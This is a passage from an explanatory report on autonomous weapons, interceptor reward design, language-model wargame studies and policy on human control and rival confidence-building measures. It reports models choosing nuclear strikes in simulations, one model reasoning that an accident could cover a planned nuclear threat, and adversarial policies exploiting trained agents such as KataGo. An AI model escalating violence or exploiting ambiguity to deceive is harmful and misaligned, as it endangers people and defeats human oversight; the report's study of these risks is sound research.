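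A simplified example shows why scarcity can make attacking worthwhile. Suppose two agents can each collect at most one apple a second, aiming takes five seconds, and a hit removes the rival for 25 seconds. If four apples grow back every second, both agents can collect at full speed, so an attacker gains nothing and loses the five apples it could have collected while aiming. If only one apple grows back every second, each agent gets half of it. An attacker then loses 2.5 apples while aiming and gains an extra 12.5 while the rival is gone.

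Agents trained with the same method can also learn to cooperate. In another of the team's games, two wolves chased prey, and if one caught it while the other was nearby, they shared the reward. The larger the reward for a joint catch, the more the wolves learned to hunt together.

The designer of an air-defence policy makes a similar choice when setting the penalty for a wrong shot. Suppose destroying a hostile drone earns 10 points, every shot costs 1, and hitting the wrong object costs w. If the chance that the object is hostile is p, a shot pays off on average when

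10p − w(1 − p) − 1 > 0, or p > (w + 1) / (w + 10).

With no penalty, the best policy shoots at anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. A penalty of 10 raises that minimum to 55%, and a penalty of 90 raises it to 91%. The sensors are the same in all three cases; only the penalty, which the designers set, differs. The formula doesn't account for a rival government's reaction, so training gives the policy no incentive to avoid crossing a rival's threshold unless the designers add a term for it.

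### Dogfights

In August 2020, programs from eight teams fought simulated duels in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five duels. Many of its hits came while it was flying straight at its opponent. Air force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide, so human pilots rarely practise them. The program also had exact data on its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and a collision would only have lost it the duel.

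DARPA and the air force then put learned policies into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA did not say which side won. The policies had to follow the safety rules for training flights, and pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time but did not need to.

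The head-on attacks of 2020 probably reflect that contest's rules more than anything inherent in learned flight, because an agent that loses points for unsafe passes has an incentive to avoid them.

Longer-range combat followed in May and June 2025, when the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft against a distant opponent and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot.

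All of these fights had a fixed beginning and end, and both sides had agreed to them. They can show how much risk a policy takes within an engagement, but none of them could grow into a wider conflict.

### Opponents that were not in the training

A policy learns to beat the opponents it trains against. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy trained only against an opponent who always plays rock will learn to play paper every time, and will then lose every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Engineers often train a policy against copies of itself so that its opponent improves as it does, but those copies may share its weaknesses.

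Adam Gleave and colleagues exposed such blind spots in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot had to run past a blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped it in 47% of games. The team then trained a blocker against that particular runner, and it won 86% of games without ever standing up properly. It fell to the ground and moved its limbs in ways that made the runner stumble, often without touching it. The runner did far better when the team hid the blocker's position from it. Gleave and others later found a similar weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Their attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo with tactics that would have failed against an amateur.

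Opposing weapons would face worse conditions, because neither side can train against the other's real software. Adaptive jammers, which change their behaviour during an encounter, would further widen the gap between training and combat. A policy that has only trained against opponents that fight to the end may have no useful response to one that circles, retreats or drifts with a dead motor. It might ignore the opponent or keep attacking. However, the odd behaviour in these experiments made the policies lose, and there is no general reason to expect it to make them more violent.

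Engineers can train a policy against a wider range of opponents, which removes some weaknesses but cannot prepare it for an enemy system they have never seen. No published experiment seems to have set weapon policies from two developers against each other to measure whether the fighting spreads.

### Eight nations and one language model

Studies of language models in crises test how a model chooses a country's actions rather than how it moves a weapon. In an early and influential study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) invented eight nations, some with conflicting aims, and had the same language model run all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The team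 tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

Every action received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. After a calm start, the average score of nations run by GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Average scores ended higher than they started for every model in every situation, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. All the models built up their armed forces.

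Nuclear strikes were rare in all but one model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions after a calm start. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, giving "We have it! Let's use it" as one of its justifications.

The score is a rough guide to violence. After a calm start, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44. But GPT-4 took no violent actions, while almost 3% of Llama's actions were violent or nuclear. Llama took only about a third as many actions as GPT-4, which kept its score down.

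The study had no human players, so it cannot show that models escalate more than people do. Rivera and colleagues point out that human players in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those were different games. The models date from 2023, and developers have replaced them several times since.

### Experts and models after a misfire

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same game. They grouped 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) then simulated such teams in separate games, writing out the advisers' discussion before choosing.

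In the first move, the teams set the rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used it and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia, and they had to plan for China's reaction. This is rare evidence about how the side responsible for a mistaken shot might behave, although the scenario was fictional.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon handle targeting. After the misfire, the models favoured certain measures, such as increasing arms production, but showed no clear pattern of being more or less aggressive than people.

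The study also measured how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first:

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The models' figures are higher than the experts' in every row, but the experts' figure is also higher than one might expect. Most of the human teams that began with restraint still did something aggressive after the misfire. The 65% figure is uncertain, with a range of 50% to 78%, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

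The models differed more clearly from people in how they reached decisions. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The models' choices did not change significantly when the advisers were all described as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. In a human team, one sceptic may talk the others out of a strike, and these simulations seem to lack that safeguard.

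### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

The most alarming results come from a tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

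Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces in the disputed area, appeared in 95% of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents built into the game made its chosen move harsher. No model used any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the other side, which backed down after only 25% of them.

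The accidents are the part of these games that most resembles a clash between machines. At least one occurred in 86% of games. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended, and its opponent saw a deliberate escalation. The side responsible sometimes tried to take advantage of this. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its accident could provide cover for a nuclear threat it had planned anyway.

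GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The study has no human players either. Payne calls its rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. History is a strict standard for a wargame, because real leaders have lives and countries to lose, and human players are also more willing to act in wargames than in reality.

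*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower figures. Researchers at CSIS and the data company Scale AI asked eight models single questions instead of having them play games. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. No model chose to use them more than 1.9% of the time.

The two results are closer than they look, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, and the decisions were independent, about 45% of games would include it. At about 9% per decision, the share would reach 95%. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, since each one raises or lowers the pressure for the next, but the calculation shows how a model that seldom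 chooses a nuclear strike could still launch one in most long games.

Language models' answers to a repeated question also vary more than one would want from an adviser. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts.

### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Payne attributes escalation mainly to the models themselves, which may lack the fear that restrained American and Soviet leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Developers also reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and Payne suspects this training explains why GPT-5.2 held back until it faced defeat at a deadline. On this view, safety training raises the threshold for violence but does not rule violence out.

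Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is far less writing on how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Governments' public statements add to the imbalance. Officials tend to sound readier to use nuclear weapons in public than they are in private, because deterrence only works if rivals believe the threats. Panda and Reddie also report that Payne blames safety training for the escalation, but the hypothesis in Payne's paper is the reverse.

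Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both the Rivera and the Lamparth studies, also suspects that the training texts cause the escalation. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes her as saying, "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that nobody really knows why.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the game may cause the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims, and they staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave one country, Red, additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms,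 which led to nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to escalate. If models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games whatever the rules, three games in a row without a strike would happen about once in 8,000 tries. But three such games would be too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could still be as high as about 60%. Besides having different aims from Payne's games, these games had players describe their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list, and a list that includes nuclear strikes may itself suggest them. The analysts acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered.

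Other experiments also suggest that the rules matter. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 42.5% of those where the players could communicate. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theory predicts this effect. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so they have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A known end may also help explain GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline.

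Lamparth's team found that instructions could have a similar effect. Their briefing listed the president's priorities, with protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when given this list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, although they became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon.

A model acting as referee can also add to the violence. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of "escalation-through-adjudication" in games where models both make moves and decide the results. Rivera's team used GPT-3.5 to decide the results, and the nations that GPT-3.5 played also escalated most.

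Yet the rules do not fully explain escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory without any risk. Only the language of the prompt changed between versions. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The aim and the options were identical, so the difference must come from what the models learned in training.

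The name of the country a model is advising also affects how often it escalates. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that added pressure towards a strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries could be sound strategy, since a weak country may depend more on its nuclear weapons.

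In an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a model had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own country's civilians by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 cases when the civilians on the other side were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so it does not hold even across one company's models.

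Lamparth and colleagues note that nuclear use went up when the American military first tried replacing human wargame players with computer models. Those programs weren't trained on strategic writing, which casts some doubt on the idea that language models escalate because of the texts they learned from. Like today's models, the older programs took into account only a narrow set of factors, which probably left out much of what makes people recoil from nuclear war.

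The explanations are compatible, because the game's objective can put a player under pressure and training can determine how the player responds. League and Dawson propose separating them by running one scenario a few hundred times with one unchanging model, varying only who sets the goals and whether the moves come from a list. This would be inexpensive. Until someone does it, the 95% figure describes three models in one game and should not be generalized to all language models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was the most common outcome, whereas every one of Payne's games produced a winner.

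### What carries over to an interceptor

An interceptor drone's software receives a radar track and a camera image, steers towards the target and checks whether the object in view matches it. In the Ukrainian systems whose design is known, a person picks the target first. The software has no national strategy and cannot threaten a rival or consider surrender, so results about language models and nuclear weapons are almost no help in predicting how it will behave.

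The research on reward applies more directly. If designers reward hits and barely penalise mistakes, the policy will attack doubtful targets. A time limit can make this worse, even without fear of defeat. Early in the flight, a policy can wait for a clearer image. Just before the battery runs out, waiting has no value, so the policy will take any shot with a positive expected value under the formula above. With no penalty for a wrong hit, that includes an object with an 11% chance of being hostile. Designers can prevent this with a larger penalty or a hard rule against late attacks, and they can test either fix in simulation before launch.

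Language models are more likely to influence interceptors through advice given at a headquarters. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but armed forces already use such models to support human decisions. A commander might ask one how many interceptors to activate, or whether they may fire without approval. In Lamparth's game, which included nearly the same question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the automatic weapon a larger part in targeting than the experts did, but more often told forces to wait until the other side had fired. RAND's human players loosened their machines' settings to show resolve, so a person who receives cautious advice may still choose the riskier setting.

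## What control can a person keep over a machine-speed engagement?

Suppose 20 drones approach a base at once, one person supervises its automatic defences, and the defences have 60 seconds to stop the attack. That leaves the supervisor three seconds per drone. In three seconds, a person can read a label on a screen and press a button, but calling a pilot by radio or asking another headquarters who owns an aircraft takes longer.

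More supervisors or earlier warning would allow more time for each drone. One supervisor needs five minutes to spend 15 seconds on each of 20 drones, while five supervisors sharing the work need one minute. In five minutes, a propeller-driven Shahed covers 15 kilometres and a jet-powered one about 33, so a single supervisor would need sensors that track all 20 drones from at least that far away.

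Suppose a proper check takes 12 seconds, so the supervisor can check only five of the 20 drones in the minute. If a person has to approve every shot, the other 15 reach the base. If the machine fires unless someone stops it, it can still defend the base, but it attacks those 15 without any human check.

If one of the 20 objects is really a friendly aircraft, a supervisor who checks five at random has a 25% chance of looking at it. Software could put the most doubtful objects at the top of the list, but this helps only if its confidence scores are reliable.

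The supervisor can still shut down the whole system. If the system fires every three seconds and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the firing, it will fire about five more shots after the first wrong one. A slower rate of fire would reduce that number but let more drones through.

### Overtrust and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this bias and short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Experiments support the direction of this claim, but they tested people taking advice from software or searching images, not crews in charge of a weapon.

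In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images of possible targets for a simulated drone strike. Participants decided whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Some deference was reasonable, because they had seen the targets only briefly and did not know the advice was random. A supervisor with three seconds per target also gets only a brief look and may not know whether the machine's advice is reliable.

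Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

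A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none, so a short training course could leave operators too trusting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

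Rare errors are also hard to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

A more accurate weapon gives its supervisor fewer errors to find, so the supervisor will probably miss a larger share of them. The weapon and supervisor together can still be safer. Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of the tools when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If those rates applied to air defence, human checks would reduce the share of wrong targets from 10% to 1.6% in one system, and from 1% to 0.3% in a more accurate one. These figures assume that the supervisor looks at every target. A supervisor who has time for a quarter of them and misses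 30% of the errors among those would catch only 17.5% of all errors.

Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Air-defence crews could practise the same way on simulated friendly aircraft during quiet periods, but simulated tracks should not appear on the screen during a real attack.

### Deciding before the attack

People can exercise more control before the shooting starts. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, says people make two judgements in this case, when a commander authorises the gun's use and when an operator chooses the automatic mode.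 Both people are judging a situation before anyone knows exactly what will fly into range, so the limits on the gun matter more than the supervisor's reflexes.

Consider a hypothetical airfield eight kilometres from a rival's border, with gun turrets, interceptor drones and a jammer. Before switching to automatic mode, its commander could set six limits:

| Limit | Setting | Escalation it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
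|---|---|---|---|
| Area | No engagement beyond 6 km | Accidental or inadvertent, from an interceptor that crosses the border | Mistakes near the airfield |
| Time | Automatic mode ends after 10 minutes unless renewed | Accidental, from false alarms in quiet periods | Accidents during an attack |
| Target type | Nothing big enough to carry a person | Accidental, from killing an aircrew | Inadvertent, if a rival objects to losing a surveillance drone |
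| Number of shots | 24, then the system asks for more | Accidental, from a long run of wrong shots | The first wrong shots |
| Lost contact | Finish attacks already under way, start no new ones | Accidental, from a weapon nobody can stop | Deliberate, if a rival jams the link and attacks |
| Wider strikes | Separate order from a higher commander | Inadvertent, from an automatic counterattack | Deliberate, if that commander gives the order |

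The area limit leaves two kilometres for wreckage and for interceptors that overshoot. It also reduces the time available, because a drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour crosses the remaining six kilometres in 54 seconds. With 20 such drones, the supervisor again has less than three seconds for each. The area can also exclude friendly positions. In February 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as decoys, and several rounds hit the Missouri. A block on firing towards the other ship could have prevented this.

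Limiting how long a system stays in automatic mode reduces the chances for a mistake. If a false target appears once an hour on average, a system left in automatic mode all day will encounter an average of 24. In ten minutes, it has about a one-in-six chance of encountering any. But somebody has to switch the mode on soon enough, and false alarms may become more frequent during an attack, when the sky is full of debris and decoys.

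A limit on target type depends on software to identify targets correctly, and Patriot software classified a crewed Tornado as a missile. The weapon's range is a more dependable safeguard, because a gun with a range of two kilometres cannot hit an airliner ten kilometres up, even if the software misidentifies it.

The shot limit caps the damage from a fault that affects every weapon at the base. It also gives an opponent a reason to send 24 cheap decoys ahead of the real attack to use up the shots. The operator can then allow more shots, which forces a person to look at the situation again but adds another decision when a minute is already too little time.

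Jamming is less of a problem at a fixed base than on a vehicle, because cables can connect the operator to the guns and launchers. Interceptors in flight still depend on radio. If one loses its link before it has locked on to a target, it could destroy itself over open ground.

These limits don't stop the airfield's own side from escalating deliberately, since the people who set them can also widen them. RAND's wargame players did so to show resolve. The defences could also escalate inadvertently while working correctly and staying within every limit, for example by shooting down an unarmed drone over the runway.

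### What American policy requires

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs weapons like these. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to test them against opponents who try realistic countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The airfield's first two limits are therefore close to what the directive already requires.

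The Congressional Research Service explains that the required human judgement goes beyond control of the trigger to cover how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Officials do not always describe it that way. One told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz points out that the phrase does not appear in the directive and that his colleagues left it out on purpose.

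Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before forces can use them. Some uses are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal checks:

- Supervised weapons may defend bases with people in them, and crewed vehicles, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised weapons may defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles that are on operations.
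- Weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so the lighter treatment applies to much of the fighting between machines. Horowitz justifies this treatment by arguing that automatic defences of bases and ships have existed for decades and that the usual reviews are enough to make them safe. His argument is reasonable for a gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles.

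The justification is weaker for the second exemption, which the Pentagon added in 2023. A weapon that protects a crewed base qualifies only if it defends against sudden or massed attacks, but the wording sets no such condition for a weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle. A supervised gun on an uncrewed patrol boat near a rival's coast could therefore qualify even if it is meant for use against a single drone that comes too close. The boat has no crew to protect, and inadvertent escalation seems most likely in this kind of ambiguous encounter.

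The third exemption does not require a supervisor. A jammer that chooses its own targets can be exempt from the senior review, although jamming can bring down an armed drone on a town or look like preparation for an attack.

Both exemptions for supervised weapons apply to "materiel" (equipment) targets. A crewed aircraft is also equipment, so the wording does not limit the weapons to targets without people aboard.

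The hypothetical airfield fits the first exemption as long as somebody can stop its weapons. If it also struck launch sites automatically, it would go beyond intercepting an attack and would need the full review. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for such a purpose without approval from that review.

The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not define "unacceptable", set a minimum time per decision, or limit the number of targets per person, so whether three seconds per target is enough depends on how one reads the definition. A system that allowed six wrong shots before anyone could stop it might still qualify if its reviewers thought six was tolerable.

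The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants waivers to be rare and the Pentagon to be more open about the reviews. It also notes that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

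President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to complete the update and must then review the policy every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify what should happen to the exemptions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the rules in force may differ from the 2023 text.

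A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also feared that an adversary might trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing such an incident, in the hope that the host country would expel American forces. Limits on area and target type would make this harder to do.

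In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would put the existing review process into law. Its other requirements include human supervision, a way to stop an engagement, manual control as a backup, and records of how the system chose its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those records would help a government explain a mistaken shot to a rival. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

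Meanwhile, Hegseth has pushed to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. In a memo of 28 September, he told officials to treat delays in approving them as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A corrected version in November requires them to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The memos concern purchases, safety reviews and radio frequencies rather than autonomy itself, but they still affect the incentives of the people who review autonomous weapons, since only refusals are recorded against them. The Senate draft would create a matching record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let officials compare the harm from waiting with the harm from mistakes.

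### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive. It has endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under this non-binding declaration, governments should train operators to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration does not require a person to approve each attack.

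Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Operators of the Ukrainian interceptors whose design is known still choose the target or confirm the kill. No published rule seems to guarantee that they always will, and a government under nightly attack has little reason to promise it.

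British policy is worded more strictly than American policy, which prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The lifecycle includes design and the settings chosen before use, so a person need not be involved at the moment of firing. The ministry's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. British and American policy would probably allow much the same thing at the airfield.

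### If only machines are targets

Supporters of delegation argue that a wrong shot at a drone destroys a machine, whereas a delay may kill people on the ground. The software also avoids the hardest legal judgements, such as whether a person is a civilian or is trying to surrender. Horowitz expects autonomous weapons to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner", and thinks it is easier to show that software can recognise ships and aircraft than to show that it can judge individual people. With three seconds per target, requiring approval for every shot means some drones will get through.

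Opponents reply that the same software and habits will spread to targets with people aboard. The software part of this argument is convincing, because a program that recognises drones can learn to recognise trucks or crewed aircraft from new training images. The directive even requires tests to show that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI, partly to correct mistakes, but the same ability makes it easier to add new targets. Just Security notes that only doctrine and policy keep some capable weapons from acting alone, and a new order can change both.

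Operators can also carry habits over from one kind of target to another, as the history of the Patriot's automatic mode shows. An operator who has watched an automatic gun hit 500 drones without an error may see little reason to treat the next kind of target differently.

Horowitz extends this reasoning from the Phalanx to a missile that finds its own target after launch, and then to an autonomous aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. In each case, he is satisfied that a commander authorised the mission and remains responsible for it. This principle of accountability is consistent, but it does not distinguish between attacking a drone and attacking a bomber with a crew. That distinction may matter most for escalation, because deaths make retaliation much more likely.

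A machine target may also have people close by. The Harpy drone, for example, hunts radars, which have crews. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer was meant to fire at a target towed by an American A-6 attack jet. It hit the jet instead, and both crew members ejected. An inquiry reportedly blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too soon.

Still, automatic engagement does not inevitably spread to new kinds of targets. The Phalanx has had an automatic mode for decades, and as far as is known this has not led the US Navy to let its ships attack other ships automatically. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review for a substantially different set of targets, unless the new use is exempt or the deputy secretary grants a waiver. How well this requirement limits the spread will depend on how often officials use the exceptions.

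The case for delegation is strongest for weapons that cannot reach a crewed aircraft at its normal height, such as the airfield's short-range guns, because mistakes about drones would not put an airliner at risk. The case is much weaker for a long-range missile, because a passing crew's only protection is the software's ability to tell whether anyone is aboard.

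## Could rules between rivals keep machine clashes small?

A commander can limit what an automatic defence may do, but the crew of a rival's ship will not know those limits. Rivals have handled similar problems through confidence-building measures, which are arrangements meant to prevent misunderstanding, such as agreements on how their forces should behave when they meet. Nearly all the evidence on how well these measures work comes from crewed ships and aircraft.

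### Two agreements for crewed ships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some collided. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required ships to follow the international rules against collisions (COLREGs) and stay well clear of each other. They could not simulate an attack by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Each side gave the other a few days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

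CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired US submarine commander Tom Shugart, finds that collisions and near-collisions between US and Soviet forces became rarer and less serious after the two governments signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but did not stop. In February 1988, for example, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Relations between the two governments were also improving when they signed, so the agreement may not be the only reason for the decline.

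The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific adopted in 2014, is voluntary. It gives crews standard radio frequencies, signals and phrases for explaining what they are doing when their ships meet by chance. It also lists actions to avoid, such as aiming a weapon or a fire-control radar. The United States and China signed a memorandum on encounters the same year and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. In 2018, a Chinese destroyer still came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea.

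Agreements like these help governments that want to avoid a clash. They cannot stop a government that wants one, but they may still limit the harm. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but CNAS thinks more might have died without the agreements.

### Craft without crews

The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and covers only crewed aircraft. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the Russian fighter that collided with an American MQ-9 drone in 2023 would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. By his reading, the 2014 code and the US-China memorandum also leave out uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, crews should not shine lasers at people, but it includes no guidance on blinding a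 drone's camera or jamming its control link. Existing rules also call for precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a round-the-clock lookout, as Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* notes.

China's seizure of an American underwater drone shows what can happen in this gap. On 15 December 2016, the USNS Bowditch, a navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two drones about 50 nautical miles from the Philippines. The drones were gliders that measured the temperature and saltiness of the sea. A Chinese navy ship sent a small boat that took one of the drones. The Bowditch's crew asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed away with it.

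Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side was to salvage the other's military vessels without consent. But it was doubtful whether a small glider counted as a military vessel, so China could call it a hazard to navigation while the United States claimed sovereign immunity for it. China returned the glider five days after taking it. Nobody was hurt, and neither government had to admit breaking a rule.

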